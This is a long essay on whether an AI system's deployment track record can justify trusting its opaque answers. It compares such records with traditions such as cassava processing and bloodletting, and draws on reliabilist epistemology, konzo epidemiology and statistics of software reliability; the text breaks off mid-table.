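# Whether AI Deployment Track Records Can Substitute for Multigenerational Selection History

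## The argument for trusting a source because of its record

People often follow advice without being able to say why it is right. One defence of doing so is that it is reasonable to follow a source again if the people who followed it before have done well, often enough and for long enough. Many traditional practices have such a record, built over generations. AI systems now advise a very large number of people, and sometimes nobody can explain how a system arrived at its answer. Such a system has been in use for a few years at most, and it is an open question how much trust so short a record can support.

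Bitter cassava releases cyanide unless people process it carefully. A cook in a village that lives on the root peels, soaks and ferments it the way her mother did, though she could not say what the soaking is for. In a clinic that uses an AI system to recommend treatments, the system recommends a different blood thinner for a patient. Neither she nor her doctor can tell how it got from her records to that recommendation, but the doctor says that the system has usually been right, and the patient takes the new pill.

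Both of them act on an *opaque answer*, an answer that the person relying on it cannot check by following the reasons for it. Whether an answer is opaque depends on who is relying on it. A toxicologist could check the cook's recipe step by step, so it would not be opaque to her. An AI system's answer is opaque to the patient, even if it comes with a list of reasons, if she cannot tell good medical reasons from bad ones.

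The recipe has a *selection history*, meaning that many groups tried varying forms of the practice over generations, and people tended to keep and copy the forms that served them. The AI system has at best a *track record*, meaning the scored outcomes of its past answers in real use. An outcome is scored when someone finds out, without relying on the system itself, whether the answer turned out well. Because the patient never deals with a bare model, the *deployed system* means everything that shapes what she receives: the model, its instructions, filters, search tools, serving software and routing (the step that decides which model handles a request).

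Someone who thinks that the patient's trust can be as well founded as the cook's has to hold something like this:

1. A person may trust an opaque answer if someone has shown that its source is reliable.
2. Long selection shows this for some traditions.
3. Enough good outcomes can show it for an AI system.
4. The people who keep the record score the outcomes correctly.
5. The record belongs to the system that is answering now.
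6. The record is long enough to show the harms that matter.

If all six premises hold, the patient may rely on the system's record much as the cook relies on her recipe's long survival. Premise 3 concerns what a record could do in principle, and premises 4 to 6 concern whether any actual record does it. Premise 2 supplies the comparison with tradition, but the case for AI could survive without it. Even if traditions deserve less trust than people give them, a good enough record might still justify trusting the software. The whole argument depends on premise 1, because anyone who thinks that only reasons can justify a belief won't be persuaded by even a million good outcomes.

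### Reliability in place of reasons

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the problem its standard form in 2009, when writing about computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its result. A large simulation has far more steps than any human could examine. If justified belief requires examining the steps, then scientists are not justified in believing most of what their simulations produce.

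Durán and Formanek (2018) rejected that requirement in *Grounds for trust*. They adapted process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs, and called the result computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if they believe it as a result of a reliable computer simulation, whether or not they understand the simulation. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms generally, including machine learning.

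Durán and Formanek borrow an example from Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso might come from a reliable machine or, by luck, from a bad one. If it came from a reliable machine, and the machine stays in the kitchen, tomorrow's cup will probably be good as well. This is why a source's record bears on its next answer. But the inference depends on the machine staying, and an update can change an AI system's answers without users being able to tell how or why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, coined the term "update opacity" for this situation. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, add that such a change can undo what users had learned about when to rely on the system.

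Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows it. Durán and Formanek also require that a researcher who relies on a checking procedure be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and the same goes for whatever those reasons rest on. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which takes up their theory, gives a practical reason for the stricter requirement. Errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, so the people answerable for a system cannot simply assume that its results are correct. Premise 1 includes the words "someone has shown" because it follows this stricter requirement.

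How does anyone show it? In 2018 Durán and Formanek listed four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement among differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

- *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, data handling, testing and maintenance.
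- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well the algorithm builds in accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers what happens when scientists and other communities debate the outputs, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them.

The history of implementations, which Durán now classes under technical performance, somewhat resembles a small-scale selection history. He writes that programming practices that visibly succeed tend to endure, while less successful ones tend to die out. Best-first search, a method for finding promising paths through a network, already had a good reputation when engineers used it in BenevolentAI, the system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A new AI system may therefore contain parts with good track records, but this doesn't settle whether the system as a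 whole deserves the same reputation.

A track record is one indicator of reliability among many, and Durán says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He takes it to be a tendency to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, with past success as evidence of it. As a caution, he cites a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On more than 1,850 ID photographs, it scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that no one is entitled to believe its verdicts, because nothing connects the curve of a mouth with the social and legal facts that make someone a criminal.

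This does less damage to premise 1 than it might seem to. Wu and Zhang had a test score from one collection of pictures, and Durán himself wonders whether it would hold up on a larger and more varied one. Nobody had checked whether the network classified strangers correctly. If someone had done so for decades in several countries and found it right 95% of the time, it would be odd to insist that its classifications were no evidence at all. Background knowledge matters here mainly because it helps people judge whether a score will hold elsewhere, and in this case it gave them strong reason to doubt that it would.

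### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They gave aspirin for pain for decades before pharmacologists worked out its mechanism, and they still cannot say with confidence why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI in medicine by comparing it to such drugs. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) breaks his comparison down into three shared features: knowledge of drugs and machine learning both rest on associations, rely on little theory, and leave the inner workings obscure. Medicine deals with this through randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

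An opaque answer can earn trust, as aspirin did before anyone knew how it worked. Most candidate drugs fail in testing, including many whose developers could explain persuasively why they should work. In drug development, good trials have been a better guide than good theories to whether a drug works.

Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish analogies that predict from analogies that suggest a way of working, and they place London's comparison in the second group. Thomas Reid used a predictive analogy in 1785 when he reasoned that the other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble Earth. The physicist George Gamow used the second kind when he treated the relation between DNA and amino acids as a code-breaking problem, which gave biologists new methods to try. The three shared features in London's comparison do not entail that testing will succeed. Experience showed that trials manage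 the risks of drugs that remained opaque.

On this reading, medicine shows how AI systems could be tested, but somebody still has to do the testing. Doctors trust lithium because of the trials behind it, and the fact that many people use an AI system is not comparable evidence. Even properly scored outcomes from ordinary use usually lack the comparison group that makes a trial persuasive.

### Reliable for whom

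Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners in accuracy, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the machine's. Hatherley objects that "surpass" has no single meaning. One can compare a doctor with a system across the whole population, in one town, in a legally protected group, or among patients with a particular disease. These comparisons may give different results, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

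An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a system diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 930 correctly. Of these patients, 900 have a common form of the disease and 100 have a rare form. The system is right in 873 of the common cases (97%) and 77 of the rare ones (77%), while the doctor is right 93% of the time on both. A patient with the rare form should prefer the doctor by a wide margin, even though the system has the better overall record.

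Durán accepts that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had a reputation for success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, the local clinicians' best judgement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a recommendation can differ from a clinician's without being wrong, and journalists had already found IBM's claims for the system inflated. Still, success in one country plainly did not show that the system would be reliable in another.

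Durán's remedy, in a second paper of the same year, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), is that an indicator confers reliability in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. If engineers validated a face-recognition system on bare faces, and travellers then start wearing surgical masks, border officers should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the engineers fix the system. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on someone noticing the masks. Another drawback is that the more narrowly people draw the group, the fewer past cases they have to judge by.

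### Rare and serious errors

Even within the right group, you can't tell much from an average about which cases will go wrong. Humphreys made this point in a 2020 talk using what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors, which are too rare to noticeably change the success rate. He held that one such error can be enough to withdraw the judgement that an algorithm is reliable.

Durán takes the challenge seriously and gives two cases. The European rocket Ariane 5 began to break up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software failed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight. NarxCare, which assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under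 her name.

Durán answers with different conditions for different failures. If a serious error does not recur when someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may be bad luck, and the judgement of reliability can stand. If it recurs, something systematic is probably wrong. Where people trusted an algorithm on a mistaken ground, as with the face classifier, they may keep relying on that ground only until a better one that would overturn their belief comes within reach. Kathryn's case is harder because people had overlooked something altogether. There he falls back on scrutiny by physicians and scientists, which can override any earlier verdict on the algorithm.

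Falling back on physicians considerably weakens the argument, because a physician who goes through Kathryn's history is checking the answer independently and to that extent no longer relying on an opaque answer. Durán would reserve such checks for critical cases, which helps only if somebody can recognize a critical case when it arrives. The allowance for bad luck is also weak, because even if a source fails only once in a thousand times, and at random, those failures belong in its record. Durán concedes that his conditions probably do not cover every case.

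His argument is stronger when he asks what Humphreys would accept instead. If a single egregious error disqualified a source, hardly any doctor or drug would qualify. Humphreys can still make the weaker objection that a success rate shows how confident to be in the next answer, but not whether to act on it. A 1% chance of error is tolerable in advice about reading glasses but alarming in the dose of a blood thinner.

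A patient may also know something that makes her different from the average patient, as Kathryn did about her pets. The success rate over all patients is then no longer the right figure for her, and because the answer is opaque, she cannot tell whether the system has already accounted for what she knows. Hatherley discusses the same problem for doctors. A specialist who disagrees with a human colleague can question the colleague's reasoning, but cannot do so with an opaque model.

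### Trust for one kind of question

These objections count far more against trusting a source in general than against trusting it on a particular kind of question. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition of computational reliabilism, which concerns a process used for a stated task, such as detecting fractures in medical images or predicting sepsis. A kind of question is defined by its topic, but also by the people it is about, the conditions of use, and what counts as a right answer.

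Durán discusses a case in which that last part caused the trouble. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted risk for pneumonia patients and ranked asthmatics as low-risk. The ranking was statistically accurate because hospitals gave asthmatics more intensive care, and fewer of them died. The network's record therefore supports its answers about which patients are likely to die under the usual care, but not about which patients can safely go home. The two questions sound alike, and a doctor who relied on the network for the second could cause a patient's death.

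Premise 1 is defensible in a narrower form. A person may trust an opaque answer if someone has shown that the source answers that kind of question reliably enough for what is at stake, and if the person knows of nothing that makes the present case an exception. This makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because each kind of question needs its own record of good outcomes. Trusting the source in general would also require a reason to think that success with one kind of question carries over to others. People are tempted to skip that step with general-purpose AI systems, because they can ask about a letter to the landlord and about warfarin in the same text box, and both answers come back in the same assured prose. The cook is less likely to make this mistake because her recipe covers only one root.

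## What survival over generations shows about a practice

The cook has never tested her recipe against any other. Under Premise 2, she doesn't need to, because earlier generations unintentionally did the testing for her. That can happen, and cassava is the standard example. But the example is less clear-cut than its fame suggests, and many useless practices are just as old.

### Selection without understanding

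Suppose twenty villages live on a slightly poisonous root, and each prepares it a little differently. The differences come from forgetfulness, shortages of time or firewood, and occasionally deliberate experiments. Children learn the version they grow up with, and adults sometimes copy a neighbour whose family looks well. Families with a bad version fall ill more often, so they raise fewer children and attract fewer imitators, and their version becomes rarer. When someone happens to add a step that helps, the process repeats from a better starting point. After enough rounds, the villages may share a long procedure that protects them, even though nobody can say what half the steps are for.

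Versions die out in this story for two reasons. Some harm their users, whether or not anyone works out why. Others are disliked because the food is bitter or the work takes all day. People can drop a version they dislike within a week, but a harmful one may take generations to die out through ill health. The two pressures can also conflict, since people will like a shortcut that saves hours and leaves the food tasting fine, even if it is slowly making them ill.

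In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, argues for trusting cultural evolution. He says it "is often much smarter than we are" because people tend to copy their healthier and more successful neighbours. He calls a practice causally opaque when people cannot readily infer what its steps do or how they depend on one another. *How should people approach traditions?*, from the University of Notre Dame, reproduces much of the relevant chapter.

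One of his examples comes from the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. They found that the most common spices are also the most effective against bacteria, and that cooks in hot climates use more of them. We would expect this pattern if families who spiced their food well had stayed healthier and others had imitated them, but hot and cold countries also differ in many other ways, including wealth.

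Another example shows how easy it is to think up a hidden function for a custom. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests, only as a possibility, that the cracks sent them in more or less random directions, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. Testing this would require comparing the catches of hunters who used the bones with those of hunters who did not. The argument that a custom must be useful simply because it has survived would apply equally well to every existing custom.

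### What each step does to cassava

Cassava is a better example because chemists can measure the poison. The root contains linamarin, a compound that gives off cyanide when it breaks down. McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, explain that the plant stores linamarin inside its cells, separate from the enzyme that breaks it down, which is in the cell walls. Grating or soaking the root destroys the cells and mixes the two. The resulting hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so people can press it out with the juice or drive it off with heat.

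The order of the steps matters because boiling or roasting the whole root first disables the enzyme and leaves the linamarin intact, and gut bacteria can then turn the linamarin into cyanide. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half the cyanide or more. In one Brazilian method of making dry flour, grinding lowers the cyanide only from about 160 milligrams per kilogram to 149, pressing lowers it to 68, and roasting lowers it to 5. Someone who judged each step by its immediate effect might well leave out the grinding, though the later steps depend on it.

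The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash cassava roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre to sit for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. They could avoid much of it by growing low-cyanide varieties. Wilson and Dufour (2002) point out in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* that these are available, yet the Tukanoans still grow mainly the poisonous ones. The poisonous varieties tend to yield more and suffer less from pests.

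The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide in cassava at successive stages of processing and found that it fell at each one. Amazonian methods typically removed 97–99% of it.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who wonders whether every step in processing cassava is necessary. She has hardly ever seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the method works. She might reasonably guess that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and if she experiments, she will find that boiling does this too and also prevents vomiting and stomach trouble. So she drops the tedious steps and has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops goitres, nerve damage or paralysed legs. Even then she would have little reason to blame the cassava, since most people eat it for years with no apparent effect. Her sensible experiment would have misled her, while following the custom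 without question would have kept her family well. If Henrich is right, an answer can deserve trust even when users can't see the reasons for it and their own checks count against it.

### The taste objection

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that anyone follows the last steps blindly. They accept that the early steps are ingenious but argue that their benefits are obvious, since people who skip them get bitter food and quickly fall ill. The two days of waiting puzzled them, so they emailed Dufour to ask whether it affected the taste. She replied that the delay improves fermentation, gives the bread "a more sourdough taste" and makes its texture more bread-like. She also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". Tukanoans prefer bread made this way and often remark on how well a woman makes it. On this account,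 a woman who cut the wait short would learn at the next meal that people liked her bread less.

Mercier and Morin acknowledge a gap in the objection. Dufour spoke of a strong cultural preference, and people often come to like whatever they grew up eating. The Tukanoans may have kept up the wait out of conformity and acquired the taste afterwards. Mercier and Morin propose giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures to see which they prefer.

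If Tukanoans kept the two-day wait only for the taste, they would have kept it even if it removed no cyanide. Its survival would then be evidence of what they like to eat, and the evidence that the bread is safe would come from Dufour's measurements. Henrich could reply that selection acted on the taste, because groups that came to like sour bread stayed healthier. That is possible, but nobody can tell it apart from a lucky coincidence from the practice's age alone.

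McKey and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that goes further. Fresh cassava roots rot soon after harvest, and people may first have grated and pressed harmless varieties to make food that would keep. Since this also removed cyanide, they would no longer have had reason to avoid poisonous varieties, which yielded more, and bitter cassava would have evolved in their fields. If so, the processing method is older than bitter cassava, and nobody had to discover how to make bitter cassava safe. Testing this requires knowing which varieties came first, which researchers did not know in 2010.

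However the recipe arose, people in the Amazon have grown cassava for some 8,000 years, and doctors have never reported konzo, a paralysis linked to its cyanide, in South America. This is some evidence that the recipe works. But many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and konzo does occur in Africa. McKey and colleagues suspect that fish helps explain the difference, because it supplies the sulphur-containing amino acids that the body uses to make cyanide less toxic. They found no South American studies that measured cyanide or its by-products in people's blood or urine. Part of the recipe's good record may therefore be due to the fish people eat.

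### Konzo and the harms nobody sees

Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago, probably without all the knowledge of how to process it. African farmers developed their own methods, some quite unlike the Amazonian ones. The African methods mostly work, but drought, hunger or the chance to sell the crop can lead people to shorten them.

Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe immediate and delayed harms from badly processed cassava. A single meal can cause vomiting, dizziness and headache within four to six hours, soon enough for people to suspect the meal. Konzo follows several weeks on a diet high in cyanide and low in protein. It comes on suddenly, usually sets in within a week, and leaves the legs permanently stiff and weak. Published papers recorded 6,788 cases up to 2009, but unofficial reports put the number at 100,000 or more in 2000.

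Even trained observers missed the cause of konzo. During the Mozambican drought of 1981, people shortened the sun-drying and more than 1,000 developed the disease. Investigators at first suspected a virus. Health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo mistook some cases for polio. Konzo is named after a fetish that Congolese hunters used to weaken the legs of their prey, and people there blamed the disease on sorcery or on divine punishment for misusing the fetish.

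A reader raised the Mozambican epidemic with Mercier and Morin, quoting Hans Rosling, a physician who had helped investigate it. Rosling wrote that everyone there had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, so nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that the symptoms sounded acute, in which case people could easily see why the rule existed. But konzo takes weeks to appear, so its link to poor processing was less obvious than he supposed. Rosling's account also shows that when a rule prevents harm, people can lose sight of the evidence for it. In Nigeria, where the usual processing works well, a survey estimated that more than 90% of cassava farmers did not regard the crop as toxic.

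Diet makes the cause even harder to find. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015), in *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, point to outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 kilometres away, had almost no konzo because they ate more protein, such as fish from the sea or Lake Victoria, or game from the forest. Among the six Congolese villages, flour in Mutombo contained about twice as much cyanide as flour in Kipesi (41 against 19 milligrams per kilogram), but konzo was half as common in Mutombo (2% against 4%). A careful observer could have wrongly concluded that flour with more cyanide was safer. Affected households in Kipesi ate worse, and Mutombo was the only village with a health centre and a secure water supply.

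Banea and colleagues fitted a formula to the six villages:

konzo prevalence = 0.06 × (% of children with high cyanide exposure) + 0.035 × (% malnutrition)

The formula gives 5.3% for Mutombo, far above the true figure. Six villages are very few to fit a formula to, but the comparison shows that a villager would not have found the cause from cyanide levels alone.

Konzo had occurred in these villages since at least 1954, and no local practice had ended it. Banea's team then taught the women to wet the flour, spread it in a thin layer, and leave it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade so that the cyanide could escape. Within a year the flour contained 8 to 12 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, and the team found no new cases. The team had no untreated villages for comparison, but the fall in cyanide makes it plausible that the wetting was responsible. People who understood the chemistry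 and could measure the poison had found in a few years a remedy that the villagers had not found in sixty years of living with the paralysis.

Researchers discovered a slower harm only recently. Children in konzo-affected areas who did not have konzo scored lower on cognitive tests than children elsewhere. Chen and Wu (2024), in *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, used one study's estimate that each extra milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour lowers a child's IQ by 0.19 points. At the Congolese median of 12.5 milligrams, the loss would be 2.37 points. The figure is uncertain, and their interval for it begins at zero. By the same arithmetic, flour at the World Health Organization's limit of 10 milligrams would mean a loss of almost two points. Parents could not notice a loss that small in one child, so they would have no reason to change how they cook. Nor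 would it make a family look noticeably less successful to its neighbours. Cultural selection could therefore miss such a harm for as long as people ate cassava.

### Cures that spread because they fail

In medicine, copying can favour the wrong practice from the start. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built a mathematical model of how home cures spread. In the model, someone who is ill tries a new cure, and other ill people who see it may copy it regardless of how well it worked. Once they have tried it, they give it up sooner the less it helps.

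In the simplest version, people display a cure only while they are ill. The average number of converts that each user makes is then

*W* = *c* / (*r* + *e* + *a* + *d*)

where *c* is the number of people a user converts per year of illness, *r* is the natural rate of recovery, *e* is the amount by which the cure speeds recovery (negative if it slows it), *a* is the rate at which users give the cure up, and *d* is the death rate. The bottom of the fraction adds together all the ways in which a display can end. A cure can keep spreading only if *W* is above 1.

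The paper assumes 12 converts a year and an illness that lasts two months on average, so *c* is 12 and *r* is 6. If an effective treatment halves the length of the illness (*e* = 6) and users give it up at a rate of only 1 a year (*a* = 1), then, ignoring deaths, *W* is 12/13, or about 0.92, and the treatment dies out. If people give up a useless treatment at three times that rate, *W* is 12/9, or about 1.33, and it can spread. *W* is higher still, at about 1.7, for a harmful treatment that doubles the length of the illness (*e* = −3), even if users give it up at a rate of 4 a year. The effective treatment dies out because its users recover quickly and so have less time to show it to others.

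These abandonment rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If people abandoned the useless cure at a rate of 10 a year, *W* would fall to 0.75. Tanaka and colleagues find that useless cures spread best where people are slow to abandon them, perhaps because social norms favour them or because they were hard to learn. Effective cures spread better when people keep displaying them after recovering, or when the illness recurs.

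The paper applies the same reasoning to food. Hunger returns every day until people eat, and they can see whether a technique produces a meal, so useless ways of getting food should be rare. This helps explain why traditional methods turn cassava into something filling, but it does much less to explain why the food is safe, because cassava that would cause konzo in a month also satisfies hunger tonight.

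Tanaka and colleagues disagree with Henrich about whom people copy. If people prefer to copy the healthy, as Henrich says, bad cures should become less common. In their 2009 paper, Tanaka and colleagues concede that only cures that worked would spread if people strongly preferred them. They argue that people copy indiscriminately, citing studies of pottery designs, baby names and dog breeds, but people have less reason to be selective about a baby name than about a cure, because a bad name doesn't kill anyone. Their better argument is that it is hard to judge someone else's cure, because that person may have had a different illness or might have recovered anyway.

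The model shows how useless cures could spread, but not that any particular cure spread this way. Still, it gives a reason not to conclude from a treatment's popularity that it works. Horse owners have burned the legs of lame horses for millennia, and many still do, although trials have found the treatment ineffective.

### Doubts that do not add up

Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, asks why people so often don't notice that a practice that has caught on is useless. He studies rituals with a practical aim, such as bringing rain, and argues that each failure does weaken belief slightly.

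Believers can blame a failure on something other than the ritual. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard recorded the explanations that the Azande of central Africa gave when their poison oracle was wrong, among them a broken taboo, witchcraft, angry ghosts and old poison. Hong uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to show what such excuses do to a rational believer's confidence:

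*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*h*) × [1 − *P*(*a*|*h*)] / [1 − *P*(*a*|*h*) *P*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the belief that the ritual works, *a* is the assumption that nothing spoiled it this time, and *d* is the failure. If a woman is 95% sure that a rain ritual works but thinks that something spoils it nine times out of ten, she should still be about 94.5% sure after one failure. If she thinks that something spoils it only half the time, she should drop to about 90%.

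Small losses of confidence can add up within one life. After twenty failures in a row, even the woman with the ready excuses should be down to about 70% confidence in the ritual. But her daughter sees her perform it as usual and hears mostly about the times when it rained, so the daughter may start out at 95% again.

Hong lists several reasons why doubt gets lost in this way. People forget failures or keep quiet about them, and traditional societies rarely keep written records that would let anyone count them. People also take their neighbours' participation for belief, though many neighbours may privately doubt the practice. Some rituals produce impressive results by chance. A diviner who predicts the sex of unborn children, for example, will be right about half the time. When a failure is too blatant to ignore, people may blame the practitioner instead of the practice. In some societies,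 people beat or even killed rainmakers who failed, and presumably then looked for more capable ones.

Treating a long tradition as a long record is dangerous. A thousand years of rainmaking might include tens of thousands of failures, but if nobody can compile them, the latest generation knows little more than the first. People could in principle learn more from a written track record, even one that covers a much shorter time.

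### Cassava and bloodletting

European doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, for fevers and most other complaints. It did no good except for a few conditions, such as an excess of iron in the blood, and it must have killed many people who were already weak. Bloodletting had age, wide use, respected practitioners and many apparently satisfied patients. If those were enough to justify trust, a patient in 1750 should have trusted it as much as the Tukanoan mother trusts her recipe.

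Hong, drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, notes that traditional societies learned to remove poisons from plants, yet kept ineffective and harmful medical practices for centuries. He calls the reason an open question and suggests that part of the answer may be whether an effective practice also feels as though it should work. Cassava fits this well if Mercier and Morin are right about taste, because the safer bread also tastes better. Bloodletting seemed to work too, because a feverish patient who has lost a pint of blood may go pale and quiet, which looks like the fever breaking.

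A cook also eats her own bread, so she quickly learns from bitterness or vomiting if something has gone badly wrong. Doctors bled other people, many of whom would have recovered or died anyway, and the recoveries made better stories. Because doctors bled most of the seriously ill, few people could compare patients who were bled with those who were not. And because doctors across Europe learned from the same few ancient authorities, their millions of bleedings amounted to far fewer independent trials.

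These differences mostly explain how people avoided the quick harms of cassava. For slow harms, cassava processing looks more like bloodletting than its reputation suggests. People in the six Congolese villages lived with konzo for decades without finding its cause, and scientists overlooked the cognitive harm until recently. The age of a practice matters less than what happened to people who did it differently. So premise 2 is true of some traditions, for harms that their users could notice or that were severe enough to affect whose practices spread.

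### What gives a selection history its value

A trustworthy selection history has four properties: many separate trials, users who bear the consequences, long exposure, and a practice that stays much the same. A substitute would need these properties in some form, or something else that serves the same purpose.

Separate trials matter because selection needs alternatives. If everyone follows one version of a practice, nobody can find out whether another would do better, and if everyone copies one authority, they all share its mistakes. The African methods of processing cassava are valuable evidence because farmers on two continents arrived at different procedures, many of which remove similar amounts of cyanide. Luck is a less likely explanation for that than for the success of a thousand villages following one ancestral recipe.

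People who bear the consequences of a bad practice have a reason to change it, and if they don't, fewer of them may be left to pass it on. Both pressures are weaker when one party chooses the practice and another suffers from it, as when an owner burns a horse's legs to treat lameness.

How long the exposure must last depends on the harm. A few dinners are enough to show that a food causes vomiting, but konzo takes weeks of eating poorly processed cassava, and the effects on children's cognition may take years to become clear. The exposure must also be able to affect which practices people keep and copy, so even centuries of eating cassava might not have eliminated a way of preparing it that lowered IQ by two points.

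Finally, the record of survival must come from the practice that people follow now. Traditions usually change slowly enough for the consequences of one version to show before people replace it with another. Conditions must also stay fairly steady, since drought can raise the cyanide in cassava root beyond what the old method removes. A Mozambican family that cut the drying short in 1981 probably still thought of their flour as the same food. But their grandparents had eaten flour dried for the full time, so their good health was very little evidence that the new flour was safe.

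## How many good outcomes are needed

Unlike a village of rainmakers, a clinic can count its failures. Suppose the doctor follows up 300 patients who took the blood thinner the AI system chose for them, and finds that the choice turned out well every time. Under premise 3, enough outcomes like these can show that the system is reliable. The rarer failures need to be, the more good outcomes are needed. The number is easy to calculate if the cases are independent of one another, but if they aren't, the same 300 outcomes may be much weaker evidence.

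### What a clean record rules out

If the system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 good outcomes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A worse system would have a smaller chance. So after seeing 300 good outcomes in a row, the doctor can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than 1% of such cases.

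The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The doctor needs 3,000 clean cases to bring the limit down from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and three million to bring it down to one in a million. A single failure raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so one bad outcome among the 300 would move the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

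"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 cases without a failure at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. If twenty clinics each used a system that failed 1% of the time, about one of them would have no failures in its first 300 cases, and people would hear about that clinic rather than the others.

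### Will the run continue?

A patient might reasonably care less about the failure rate than about whether the good run will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Nobody knows λ, so they begin with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. They then average over all the values, giving more weight to those that make the clean run likely. The chance of surviving *s* more hours is

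∫ e^(−λ(*t*+*s*)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*t*) dλ = [1/(*t* + *s*)] ÷ [1/*t*] = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

This is a problem for anyone who needs very high reliability. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Starting from a flat prior, engineers would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have even odds that it will last another billion. The requirement isn't excessive, because at one failure per billion hours, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such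 systems.

Good background evidence could justify a more favourable prior than a flat one. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who wants a median life of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. The developer's reputation isn't enough to justify that belief. If all ten of its earlier products met the standard, and the eleventh is similar, a comparable calculation gives the eleventh a chance of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, of meeting it too.

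### Diminishing returns from debugging

Developers also repair what goes wrong, so one might hope that reliability would grow quickly with use. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test data of a military-style command and control system, whose engineers fixed faults as failures revealed them. After every ten failures or so, a statistical model estimated how long the program would run before the next one. Some of their results, in units of running time:

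| Failures so far | Total testing time | Expected time to next failure | Testing time ÷ expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

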